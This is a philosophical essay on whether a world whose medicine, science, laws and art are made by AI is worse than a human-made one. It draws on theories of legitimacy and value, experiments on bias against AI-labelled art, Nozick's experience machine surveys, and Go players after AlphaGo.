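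People also take pride in work they had no part in. Greeks are proud of the Parthenon, and people who have never studied biology are proud that humans defeated smallpox. Many of the same people feel shame at their country's past crimes, and we don't usually tell them that those crimes had nothing to do with them. If inherited shame makes sense, inherited pride probably does too, though a sceptic will call it claiming credit for other people's efforts.

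Such pride offers only limited support for the human-made world. Margalit and Raz observe that people can belong to a nation without accomplishing anything. One can be a good or a bad Irishman, but being Irish is not an achievement, and they think this makes belonging a more secure basis for a sense of identity. Humans in the AI-made world would likewise remain human whatever the AI accomplished. If their ancestors had a history before the AI took over, they could still be proud of it. Having nothing to add to it on the same scale would be a loss, but it would not take away what earlier people did.

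### When no people rules another

Someone who compares AI government to a benign colony also has to show that both involve the same wrong. Ypi defines colonialism as a relation between political collectives, in which one people subjugates another. An AI that governs everyone alike may not be a people. It need not treat any group of humans as inferior to another, and no foreign country grows rich from its rule. Much of what was humiliating about colonial government is therefore absent. It would return if a few humans controlled the AI, but then those humans would be ruling the rest, rather than the AI ruling everyone.

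How the AI came to govern also matters. Ypi quotes Gandhi's "Quit India" speech of 1942, in which he said that power would belong to the people of India and that they would decide to whom to entrust it. By that standard, a people that freely entrusts its government to an AI has governed itself at least once, but later generations have not. Ypi suggests that citizens' lack of consent to the state they were born into is less troubling because they are like children who will one day take charge of the household. Under an AI whose rule nobody can revoke, they never take charge. The comparison would still hold if each generation could take power back and knew how to use it.

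Stilz's theory is more favourable to AI government than one might expect. She considers a government legitimate, even if it began badly and is not fully democratic, if it protects basic rights, including freedom of speech, and most of its people willingly affirm it. American planters overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, but she reports that 93 percent of voters later favoured statehood, and she thinks this ended the case for restoring independence. People in the AI-made world might affirm their institutions just as strongly.

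Stilz thinks citizens are the makers of their state because it cannot work without their cooperation. An AI, however, might not need taxpayers, jurors or police officers, and could keep the courts running without anyone's support. Its people would be more like her tourist in Brazil, who is glad that the country has laws but would not mind if Argentina annexed it and supplied different ones. Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions that no longer need people will stop serving them. If Stilz is right about citizens as makers, people lose something even if such institutions keep serving them perfectly.

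### Many contributors and no single author

A modest version of the claim holds up despite these objections. It is good for people to belong to communities whose members willingly and knowingly make the things they share, and can remake them when they go wrong. This doesn't require a master plan, or everyone to take part all the time. The most ambitious version, that humanity is a single agent with a destiny that AI would take away, fails because humanity is not organized enough to be an agent and never had a plan.

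The modest version still gives people a reason to want more than private achievement. A woman who sings the alto line of a Bach chorale alone in her kitchen may use as much skill as she would in a choir, but she is not helping to perform the chorale. Likewise, Ben's work on his virus contributes nothing to medicine. People in the AI-made world could sing in real choirs and run clubs, festivals and perhaps towns together, but they would have no shared work on the largest projects, such as medicine, science and law.

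This helps to explain why someone might accept a vaccine developed by an AI but refuse to be governed by one, as Amodei does in public. At most a few thousand researchers would have worked together on the vaccine, and patients would only have received it. But all citizens can take part in making their laws, and they would all lose that role if an AI made the laws. A community that automated its laboratories and kept its parliament would therefore give up rather little collective self-authorship.

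On this version, the loss falls on people who would have valued taking part, so a welfarist can recognize it. It is much harder to show that a world is worse for lacking human authorship when nobody in it minds. If everyone felt about government as Einstein did, Stilz would see far less reason to object to benevolent foreign rule, and the same reasoning would apply to rule by an AI. Mill would still object that such people had become passive, though Einstein was hardly passive. Stilz expects that most people would protest if a just foreign power annexed their country, but acknowledges that this is an empirical question.

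## Whether a thing's origin can change its worth

In the arguments covered so far, the vaccine, the physics and the laws of the AI-made world keep their full value, and any loss falls on the people who might have produced them. A bolder claim is that the things themselves are worth less because humans did not make them.

The claim is about final value, the value a thing has for its own sake, not its price or usefulness. A score in Bach's handwriting costs more than a printed copy, and scholars can learn from it how he worked, but neither fact gives it more final value.

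### Can history affect final value?

G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) shaped the modern debate, thought a thing's origin could not change its worth, because only its internal properties count. His test was to imagine the thing existing alone. A poem imagined this way has no poet, so on this test an AI's poem is worth exactly as much as a human's poem with the same words. *Value theory* (2014) presents Moore's view as a strict one with several competitors.

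Moore allowed that origins could matter in another way. He called a whole an organic unity if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. He thought, for example, that a beautiful object nobody sees and consciousness by itself each have little value, but that a person's appreciation of a beautiful object is one of the greatest goods. Bradford makes this kind of claim when she holds that will and reason are worth more combined in one achievement than apart.

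Suppose a poem is worth 10 by itself and the poet's labour is worth 2, but the two together are worth 15. The extra 3 belongs to the whole, which Moore called an organic unity. He insisted that a part has the same value in every whole, so the poem is still worth 10, as is an identical poem by an AI. Someone can therefore use organic unities to argue that the human-made world is better, but not that the poems in it are better.

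Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, rejects the assumption behind Moore's test. She argues that philosophers have confused the distinction between ends and means with the distinction between unconditional and conditional goods. A thing can be good as an end, but only under some condition. People may prize a mink coat for its own sake, though it would have no such value if nobody wanted one. Perhaps a poem is good as an end only if a person wrote it.

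In *Rethinking intrinsic value*, Kagan (1998) likewise argues that we should leave open whether a thing's relations to other things can affect its value for its own sake. His best-known example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. A physically identical pen from the same workshop could have none of its significance. Kagan even thinks that a thing's value for its own sake may depend partly on its having been useful, as the pen was.

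Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. An opponent can say that the dress itself has no special value and that we value only the fact that Diana wore it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that such facts have value only through the things they involve. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that none of these famous examples can have final value. The example of Lincoln's pen is open to doubt, since people seem to treasure it for the sake of Lincoln or of emancipation, much as a widow keeps her husband's watch for his sake.

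Even if the examples succeed, they give little support to someone who objects to AI's products. That objection needs examples of things valued for their maker. Lincoln's pen and the dress matter because of who used them and what happened next. By that standard, the first vial of an AI's vaccine would belong in a museum as much as the first vial of a human one, because it too ended a disease that killed children.

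### The restored dunes

In Robert Elliot's *Faking Nature*, a mining company wants to clear an area of sand dunes, extract the minerals and then put everything back. Elliot calls the claim that this would restore the area's full value the "restoration thesis". He was writing about a then-current dispute over sand mining on Fraser Island, which Australia's deputy prime minister had suggested could resume once the public knew more about the reclamation work.

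Elliot supposes that the engineers do so well that close inspection reveals no difference. An engineer might then argue that two landscapes exactly alike must be equally valuable. Elliot replies that the engineer begs the question by assuming that only differences within the landscapes can affect their value, when the dispute is about whether their history counts too. The same reply applies to Moore's test of imagining a poem existing by itself.

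Elliot also imagines someone who treasures a delicate carving until they discover that it is made from the bone of a person killed to provide it. In another case, John, who loves wilderness, walks through a forest he believes is untouched, though people replanted it after strip-mining. Elliot thinks the forest is worth far more than a plastic imitation would be, but still less than what John values most. John's ignorance doesn't change this, since a person can lose something of value without noticing.

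The carving shows that a wicked origin can spoil a thing, but not that an innocent origin can do so merely because it isn't human. The forest is a closer parallel, but John wants a place that humans did *not* make. Elliot says that we value forests and rivers partly because they exist independently of us, and that we may value cities and dams for the human achievement they represent. An AI's symphony is neither wild nor a human achievement in the usual sense, so someone could regret that no person composed it, or could admire it as people admire a mountain.

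Mining also destroys something that was already there, whereas an AI's vaccine does not destroy a human one. The vaccine is more like a new forest on land that was always bare. Elliot accepts that enriching a barren landscape may be good, and that naturalness does not make everything better, since diseases are natural too. He also describes the lost value as one consideration among many, which others may outweigh.

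*"Faking Nature": A Review* raises two further objections. The first is that the comparison with fakes is unfair, because forgers deceive people and someone who openly restores a landscape does not. The second is that the fact that some people value untouched areas more does not show that those areas are more valuable. The second objection is harder for Elliot to answer, though he could ask, as Yudkowsky asked Hanson, what else anyone could base a judgment of value on.

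### Perfect forgeries

Suppose that someone has promised you a Vermeer for your birthday, and you receive an exact replica of a Vermeer that no longer exists. In Elliot's example, your pleasure soon fades, and being told that the two paintings look the same does not restore it. One explanation is that you might someday learn to see a difference. Elliot had long admired a stand of mountain ash before he discovered that people had planted it to replace a burnt forest. An expert would have known at once from the trees' even height. But this explanation cannot show what is wrong with a perfect replica, or with a poem that matches another word for word.

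The philosopher Denis Dutton gave a better explanation. He argued that every work of art is partly a performance, and that a forger misrepresents what the performer achieved. Vermeer had to work out how to paint the light on a wall, while a copyist can follow Vermeer's solution. This also explains why a forgery can lose its standing even when it copies no existing picture. In the 1930s, Han van Meegeren painted new scenes in Vermeer's manner, and a leading expert hailed one of them as a masterpiece. After van Meegeren confessed in 1945, people came to see that painting as a curiosity.

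An AI's painting need not have either fault, since it can be a new composition and be labelled as an AI's work. But Elliot considers it part of what a Vermeer is that a man painted it with certain intentions at a certain stage of his artistic development. An AI's painting may lack that kind of origin. If such an origin matters in itself, the AI's painting is worth less even when it is original and honestly labelled.

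### What labels do to ratings

Psychologists have tested whether people think this way by showing them the same work under different labels. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) is a meta-analysis of such experiments. Knowing that AI was involved had a moderate negative effect on judgments about a work's meaning (26 studies) and a small negative effect on emotional responses and liking (27 studies). It also had a small effect on how people perceived basic visual features (6 studies).

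The effects varied a great deal. According to *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026), they were weaker among younger people and stronger in online studies than in laboratories or galleries. De Rooij told Dolan that the bias nearly disappears in some settings. He also warned that many studies presented AI as an independent artist, which is not how artists usually use it. But AI working independently is the relevant case for the AI-made world.

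Results for writing are similar. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments in which about 27,000 participants read texts labeled as written by either an AI or a person. The AI label lowered evaluations by 6.2 percent on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Most of the texts came from ChatGPT, but the penalty also appeared when 1,572 people read prize-winning stories by human authors. Labeling a story as written by a person with AI lowered its appeal about as much as labeling it as written by AI alone. But in one experiment, the label made no significant difference to whether people would give up a ten-cent bonus to read another sample.

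*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) found that human judges favoured literary texts labelled as human-written by 13.7 percentage points. The effect was 0.28 on Cohen's *h*, a measure of the gap between two proportions, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. AI models favoured these texts by 34.3 points (*h* = 0.70), a bias Haverals suggests they absorbed from human culture.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect of author labels on readers' ratings of stories. In the study, 254 people each read one of two very short stories, both written by Claude. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with a human name attached, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no author given. The study was too small to detect small effects. The AI label's average was about 4 percent below the human one, so the result is consistent with a true penalty of 6 percent.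 But the unlabelled stories had the lowest average, which would be unexpected if readers simply mark work down when they lack evidence of a human author.

The label did change how much work people thought the story had taken. They typically guessed 148 minutes if they thought a person had written it, and 6 minutes if they thought an AI had. People who thought it had taken more work also enjoyed it more, even among readers who knew it came from an AI.

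Some of these ratings plausibly reflect a real difference in worth. Calling a painting creative or skilful partly describes how it was made, so a viewer who learns that AI made it has a reason to change the rating. The largest effects in de Rooij's analysis are on judgments of this sort. But people also gave lower ratings to features such as how vivid the colours are, which don't depend on who made the picture. At least part of the effect therefore looks like a general dislike that lowers whatever ratings people are asked to give.

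People's preferences differ when nobody tells them who made what. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made and then named a favourite. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6 percent of the time. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47 percent of favourites were AI-made. In every group, from the most hostile to the most enthusiastic, at least a third of people chose an AI-made picture they believed was human-made.

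Elliot would say that these people made a mistake, like someone who admires a replica without knowing it is one. A person who thinks only the picture matters would say that they judged it correctly and would be mistaken only if they rated it lower after learning its origin. The data fit both descriptions. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether people liked a picture because they thought a human had made it, or thought a human had made it because they liked it.

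### Poems, constitutions and painkillers

The claim that origin matters is far more plausible for some goods than for others. A painkiller is good because it stops pain, and it does so whoever invented it. One developed through cruel experiments works just as well, though a patient may have qualms about taking it.

The value of some writing depends heavily on who wrote it. If an AI had produced Anne Frank's diary word for word, it would be moving fiction rather than a girl's account of her life in hiding. Part of the difference is that the real diary is evidence of what happened. But even if historians had already learned everything they could from it, most people would still think it mattered that the words were hers. Other writing depends less on its author. A limerick or a good crossword clue can be just as funny whoever wrote it.

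It is harder to say whether a constitution's origin affects its worth. American occupation officials drafted Japan's postwar constitution in about a week in February 1946, and the Japanese parliament debated, revised and passed it. Some Japanese nationalists have wanted to replace it ever since because foreigners wrote it, while many other citizens defend it as their own. If the defenders are right, a people can make a constitution theirs by adopting it and living under it, and who drafted it matters much less. Presumably they could do the same with one drafted by an AI, provided they were free to reject or amend it.

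Art was one of the goods the two worlds were supposed to share. If a poem's worth depends partly on who wrote it, their literature matches only in its wording, and the AI-made world's literature may be worth less, though its medicine is not. How much less the literature is worth also depends on what people there read, since they still have Homer and can still write poems for one another.

### Counting the loss once

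Comparing a human's poem with an AI's can count the lack of human achievement twice. Suppose that writing a great poem adds 5 units of value to the poet's life. If an AI writes an identical poem, nobody gains those 5 units. A critic who also takes 5 off the value of the AI's poem, because no one achieved anything by writing it, makes the AI's version seem 10 units worse, when the missing achievement accounts for only 5.

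To check whether people lose anything when what they receive was not made by a human, we can keep the human achievement and change only what they receive. Suppose a poet, Ada, writes an elegy for her brother and locks it in a drawer. An AI that has never seen it composes the same elegy, and the public reads the AI's version. Ada has her full achievement. If readers are still missing something, perhaps because they wanted to hear from someone who had known that grief, we should count their loss separately. Now suppose a virologist locks away a vaccine and patients get an identical one from an AI. The patients are missing nothing, so the only loss left to count is whatever the researchers lose.

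Other versions of the error are easier to miss. Bradford's overall value of an achievement includes the value of its product, so adding it to the value of the children's protection counts that protection twice. Likewise, if the extra 3 in Moore's sum is just the value of the achievement, adding both counts that value twice. Someone who values Diana's dress because she wore it should not add a further sum for the fact that she wore it.

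It is easy to make a similar mistake about the experiments. If readers in the AI-made world enjoyed its poems less because they knew an AI had written them, they would lose pleasure, but the poems would be no worse for it. The comparison already holds pleasure equal. Likewise, if citizens regret that an AI wrote their constitution because they wanted a part in writing it, they have lost self-government, but the constitution itself may be as good as any other.

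## What Nozick's machines show

If a vaccine developed by an AI is worth as much as one developed by people, any loss must lie in people no longer doing the work. Someone who feels that loss can appeal to Robert Nozick's experience machine, the best-known argument that people care about more than how their lives feel. But Nozick described three machines, and a world made by AI most resembles the third, which he covered in one sentence.

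### Three machines

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you feel as if you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank. You choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and while you are in the tank you don't know you are there. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. If nothing matters except how life feels, you should plug in.

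Nozick gives three reasons to refuse. We want to write the novel, not just feel as if we had written it. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly. Finally, the machine confines us to a reality that people invented and cuts us off from anything deeper.

The transformation machine addresses the worry about character by turning you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, provided you are still you. You could make yourself brave and then enter the tank, but Nozick thinks that surely nobody would, so something must matter besides experience and character. One thing still missing is any effect on the world, since a brave person in the tank can't rescue anyone.

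The result machine "produces in the world any result you would produce" and adds your contribution to anything you would have done with others. If you would have written a novel, the novel exists and people can read it. Nozick doesn't say whether you spend your days in the tank or out of it, and he declines to pursue the details. He finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines. He suggests that perhaps we want "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality."

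That suggestion combines a wish for contact with reality and a wish to live our own lives. The experience machine frustrates both, so a person who refuses it may care about only one. A result machine used outside the tank frustrates only the wish to do things ourselves.

### The machine that resembles the AI-made world

Unlike people in the experience machine, people in the AI-made world have real friends and study true theorems, and the disease really has gone. They lack only the experience of having produced these results themselves. Someone who refuses the experience machine because they hate being deceived has no reason to object to this.

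Much of what Nozick says does concern deception. In a 1989 discussion, he asks whether we would want our children to have happy lives that depended on lies they never discovered. In his example, critics only pretend to admire their art, their spouses have secret affairs, and their own children detest them. Few people would want this for a child. But the deceived artist still chooses what to paint and paints it, so the example shows that we care about truth but gives little evidence about whether we care about agency.

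Nozick also says that we want to alter reality ourselves, and that a person in the experience machine would not choose anything freely. The objection about choice barely applies to the AI-made world, where people choose their own spouses, religions and projects. They also alter reality, though not by curing diseases or writing laws.

The result machine's results depend on its user, so a better novelist gets a better novel. If every member of a parliament used one, the chamber would be empty, but the same laws would pass as if the members had debated them. In the AI-made world, the laws don't depend on what people would have decided, so people lack even this indirect influence.

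On the other hand, the result machine can take over anything, while the AI in the AI-made world leaves people a great deal to do. How much it matters that a machine takes over an activity depends on the activity. A machine that brought up your daughter exactly as you would have done would be living part of your life for you, which isn't true of a dishwasher. Nozick thought that even the experience machine might be acceptable in small doses. His complaint therefore applies strongly to Ben, who planned his life around finding a vaccine, and much less to the neighbour who restores boats.

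### Why people refuse

Most people refuse the experience machine. The philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's original case to 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). Of 1,642 philosophers in PhilPeople's *Survey Results* (2020), 77 percent said they would not enter and 13 percent said they would.

Felipe De Brigard tested whether this reflects a concern for reality by reversing the choice. He had students imagine being told that they had, by mistake, spent their whole lives in an experience machine, and asked whether they wanted to unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 percent chose reality when they knew nothing about their real lives. Only 13 percent did when their real lives were in a maximum security prison, and 50 percent did when they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

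If people cared greatly about reality, more of De Brigard's participants should have chosen to leave the machine for a real life in Monaco. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, concludes that status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, explains both his results and the usual refusal of Nozick's machine. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates the bias with students who were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar. Only about 10 percent swapped when offered the chance, although about half should have received the item they liked less.

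But De Brigard had only 24 students in each group, and the philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that unplugging might have meant losing everyone they knew as well as a familiar life. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested the importance of relationships with American participants recruited online. Of 140 people offered a place in a machine, 42 percent thought accepting would be best for them. In another group of 101, given a scenario where all their family and friends had entered machines of their own, 68 percent thought so. Staying outside would have preserved all their freedom to act in the real world, but for most people this did not make up for losing their families and missing the machine's pleasures.

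Weijers also tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger named Boris. Boris learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently. Of 77 students, 55 percent said the machine would be best for him, compared with 16 percent who would enter Nozick's machine themselves.

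Weijers later broke down this shift of about 40 points. Removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger accounted for 12, and splitting the stranger's past between machine and reality accounted for another 12. The effect of choosing for a stranger is hard to interpret. It may make people more impartial, but they also know nothing about the stranger's ambitions, so they may think mainly of his comfort.

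### Equal pleasure and milder devices

Boris would enjoy life in the machine far more than real life, so people could recommend the machine while still thinking that reality has some value. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore described the two lives as equally happy. Of 81 participants, 73 said Boris should choose real life.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. It also calls reality a "freebie" here, because choosing it means giving up nothing, so anyone with any doubt that only pleasure counts should choose the real life. Rowland did ask people to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself. These explanations reasonably answer the first objection, but the result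 still cannot show how much people would give up for reality.

A survey about the human-made and AI-made worlds would have the same weakness. Because the two worlds are otherwise equally good, anyone who even slightly suspects that human authorship matters should pick the human-made one. Everyone could therefore pick it while thinking that authorship is worth almost nothing.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the machine with less drastic offers, including a pill that gives pleasant experiences and another that improves a person's overall functioning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 percent accepted the machine and 53 percent accepted the experience pill. The experience pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, and someone who takes it can go on working, voting and raising children. Yet nearly half of the participants refused it. They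 may have wanted their feelings to suit their circumstances, or disliked the idea of such a drug. Either motive could also lead people to refuse the machine, so we can't assume that everyone who refuses it does so out of concern for truth or agency.

Weijers came closest to varying agency by itself, although that was not the purpose of the study. In an earlier version of the Boris case, people in the machine really made autonomous decisions, whereas in the later version they only seemed to. Of 124 students, 75 (60 percent) recommended the machine with real autonomy, compared with 55 percent for the later version. We would expect a drop if people cared about agency, but a difference of about six points between groups of this size could easily be chance.

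None of the experiments that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys tests the result machine. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, again attributes refusals to psychological factors such as status quo bias and risk aversion, and adds that people find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life. But people in Second Life decide what to do and whom to talk to. If their lives there go well, this suggests that people can do without physical surroundings, but not that they can do without agency.

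One could test whether people value their own agency by telling them that a machine will finish a project they care about exactly as they would have, that they will know the machine did it, and that their friends and everything else will stay the same. One could then offer better results and see how much better they had to be before people agreed to hand the project over. Experiments in which people pay to keep control of their decisions are closer to this test than any version of the experience machine.

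### How far the hedonist replies go

A hedonist only has to show that something other than the value of reality explains why people refuse to plug in. Status quo bias is one such explanation, and the experiments support it. But Weijers concludes only that the fairest version of the case gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which wellbeing depends entirely on experience. In that version, 45 percent of students still chose reality for Boris, although it would give him much less enjoyment.

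Another explanation is that people don't trust the machine. They worry that it will break down, even though the story says it works perfectly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about a third of those who refused in Weijers's test gave reasons like this, which ignored the terms of the story. Guido Löhr found that 46 percent of the philosophers who preferred reality and 39 percent of the laypeople gave reasons that either ignored the story's terms or relied on details they had added. Philosophers were also only slightly more consistent than laypeople from one version to the next, so a hedonist need not treat their intuitions as expert judgments.

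But more than half of those who preferred reality in Löhr's study did not make these mistakes. What counts as a mistake is also debatable. Weijers classed some people who found the machine "scary or unnatural" as having overactive imaginations, but Nozick himself refused the machine partly because it is artificial.

People may also refuse to plug in because others depend on them. One of Löhr's philosophers objected that his girlfriend would be sad. Nozick removes this reason by letting everyone plug in, but people may find it hard to set such duties aside. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think morality affects our judgment even when we compare two equally pleasant lives, as Crisp does in defending hedonism. In their view, we admire the life outside the machine more because it contributes something to the world, and so we wrongly judge it better for the person who lives it.

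The result machine lets us check this. Suppose a woman in a tank experiences writing novels and curing diseases while a result machine gives the world the same novels and cures. Nobody else loses anything by her being there, so her failure to contribute to other people's lives cannot be why her life still seems to lack something. But she is also deceived about what she is doing. To find out whether agency matters, we have to take her out of the tank and tell her the truth, which puts her in much the same position as a scientist in the AI-made world.

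The hedonist replies therefore weaken the case against the AI-made world more than the case against hedonism. A critic of hedonism only needs people to value something besides pleasure, whether truth, friendship or anything else, but a critic of the AI-made world needs them to value agency, because people in that world already have the other things. The refusals that the hedonist replies don't explain away might all come from people who don't want to live in an illusion.

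### A machine for everyone

Nozick asks what one person would choose for himself, while Frischmann and Selinger (2020), in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, ask what kind of world we should build for other people.

They begin with a version of Nozick's case in which life is identical inside and outside the machine. A hedonist should be willing to let a coin flip decide whether to enter, but they expect most people would refuse because they value free will. They also expect that most people who learned they were already in a machine would stay. They explain this by free will too, since people would doubt what they were told and bet that the life they know is free. This may be right, but an explanation that fits both staying out and staying in gets little support from either choice, and status quo bias predicts both as well.

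In a thought experiment called the Experience Machine n.0, companies connect sensors and automated systems over several decades until one smart environment covers the Earth and gives everyone the greatest possible happiness at the lowest social cost. People live in this environment rather than plugging into a machine in a tank. Deciding, learning and dealing with other people take time and trouble, so the system tends to do them for us. It also shapes our tastes, because it can satisfy people with the least effort by making them want what is easy to supply. The system would determine whether we became contented fools or happy sages.

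Frischmann and Selinger think few people would build this world, because building it would force everyone to live in it. When they asked Singer, he replied that he was "a sufficiently hardcore hedonist" to regard democracy as a means, and that the greatest happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be worth more. His answer is consistent, since a hedonist has to accept that such happiness would matter more than democracy.

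In a 2021 study of a related case, the philosopher Kimberly Inglis asked whether it would be good to aim for a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that produces pure pleasure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only 5.3 percent said yes. But this machine provides a constant high, like heroin, and no virtual world. People who found that boring or disgusting might feel differently about a planet of happy sages.

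The AI-made world need not share the worst features of the Experience Machine n.0, because its AI can produce medicine and laws without deciding what people want or how they spend their days. If it did train people to be content with its rule, the objection to Ben's manipulative adviser would apply to its treatment of everyone. Frischmann and Selinger worry that this could happen gradually, with each generation growing up to accept a little more. They admit that earlier generations also shaped our present resistance. They answer that deferring to people's choices makes sense only if those people can choose freely, and that if we can, it would be wrong to deny future generations the same ability.

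A virologist who turns down a personal result machine can carry on with research that patients still need. In a civilization where AI has already found the cures, she can still do the research, but patients no longer need it, and she cannot opt out of that civilization. People who would like to live where human research matters lose that option because of what others have built.

Refusing to build such a civilization also imposes on people, including children who would have had the vaccine sooner and the many adults who would happily leave research to an AI. Frischmann and Selinger want a world that leaves room for different ideas of a good life, including the freedom to switch such systems off. An AI-made world could partly provide this by setting aside self-governing towns or fields of science closed to AI. Doing the same for medicine would require letting patients wait for cures that an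 AI could already have found.

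## Whether human effort keeps its value when AI can do everything better

Barring AI from competitive board games, unlike barring it from medical research, makes nobody wait for a cure. Tournament players already may not consult a program, so people still win and lose by their own moves. But this was not enough for Lee Sedol, the South Korean Go champion who lost four games out of five to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, saying that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated".

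Lee could still play Go superbly, so his case shows the difference between doing something well and being the best at it. In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brett Karlan asks whether Lee's statement gives anyone else a reason to despair. He notes that Lee may also have had political reasons for leaving Korean Go.

### What a champion loses

On the most natural reading, Lee lost the chance to be the greatest player of all time. Karlan thinks being the greatest is worth little in itself. If the universe contained only five Go players, all untalented, one would still be the greatest. And if two brilliant players played a long series of games and the same one always narrowly won, nearly all the value would lie in the games rather than in the winner's rank.

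Karlan also doubts that AlphaGo belongs in the ranking. Go isn't difficult for it, and it probably has no beliefs about what it is doing, so on an account like Bradford's it may achieve nothing. Karlan points out that a fighter jet can outpace Usain Bolt without diminishing Bolt's achievements. The comparison is a little unfair to Lee, because a jet doesn't run, while AlphaGo played by the rules of Go and beat him at the game he had devoted his life to.

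Karlan has a better answer for someone who minds being outdone by AI at thinking in particular. Perfectionists value capacities that are essential to human beings, even if other beings have them too. If aliens arrived who could reason as well as people do, human reasoning would be no less worth developing.

Another worry is that AI will make things too easy to count as achievements. Karlan replies that this would follow only if people were already near the limit of what they can do. Otherwise they will use the help to reach a higher standard, much as gymnasts now perform harder vaults than they did in the 1940s. His reply works for an AI that trains people, but not for one that tells them which moves to make while they play, because then they contribute very little.

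Lee's later remarks suggest a loss that neither reading covers. The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI* reports that he saw Go as an art form and an extension of his own personality. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports that he said in 2024 that people used to be in awe of originality, and that much of that had vanished. In Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he said that learning Go from an AI feels like looking at the answer sheet.

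Before AlphaGo, a professional Go player who found a strong new opening had discovered something nobody knew. Now a program can evaluate the opening at once, and may have played it already. A player can still work it out alone, but other players no longer depend on that work to learn about the opening.

### Chess and Go since the machines won

Chess players have faced Lee's problem since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and they have kept playing. Karlan cites a 2020 report that chess had never been more popular, judging by registrations on the largest chess website, Chess.com. The site passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Accounts overstate the number of players, but the figures show that people will take up a game even when their own phones could beat them at it. They don't show that strong programs make a game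 popular, because the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many of the players.

Spectators also prefer to watch people. Chess programs play far better than humans, but their championships draw far smaller audiences. The match in which Gukesh Dommaraju won the human title in 2024 had a prize fund of $2.5 million, even though anyone watching could run a free program that showed his mistakes.

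Human play has improved as well. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo appeared. They also tried new moves more often. This supports Karlan's claim that people were not near their limit, though some of the gain may come from memorising what programs recommend, which is what Lee disliked. Go has not boomed as chess has, but the number of players in Japan was falling long before AlphaGo, so it is hard to say how AI affected the game's popularity.

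Chess and Go are favourable cases for the view that human effort keeps its value, because nobody ever needed the moves for anything outside the game. Mental arithmetic has fared worse. Observatories and engineering firms once employed people called computers to do calculations by hand, until electronic machines took over. Enthusiasts still hold a world cup, but few adults now train seriously. Multiplying eight-digit numbers in one's head is as difficult as ever, but employers no longer pay people to become good at arithmetic.

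Karlan calls this displacement and considers it the most serious form of Lee's worry. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Working out these shapes used to take skill and ingenuity, and biology departments paid for that skill because they needed the results. He expects that if a program supplies the results, people could still learn the skill for its own sake, but universities would stop supporting it.

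Karlan also fears that only rich people will be able to afford the AI training that top performance requires, and wrote that he would be very surprised to see freely available programs with anything like AlphaGo's computing power. For Go, this fear was misplaced. KataGo, which is free to download, plays better than human professionals on an ordinary gaming computer because it needs much less computing power than AlphaGo did. Lee Sedol now thinks AI could make the game easier to take up, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*. But he expects AI to widen gaps in society at large, as Jo (2026) reports in *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps*. Karlan may also yet be right about sciences that need expensive laboratories.

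### Unnecessary obstacles

If predicting the shapes of proteins became a game, would it be worth playing? In *The Grasshopper* (2014, first published in 1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his full definition, a player pursues a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient way of reaching it, so a golfer may not carry the ball there by hand. The player accepts those rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would use the machine if he had one.

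AI does little damage to golf or chess because players had already turned down easier ways of reaching their goal, and AI is another one they can refuse. A virologist, by contrast, works through hundreds of candidates because she knows no quicker way to get a vaccine. Once an AI can provide one, she has to either stop or treat her research as a game.

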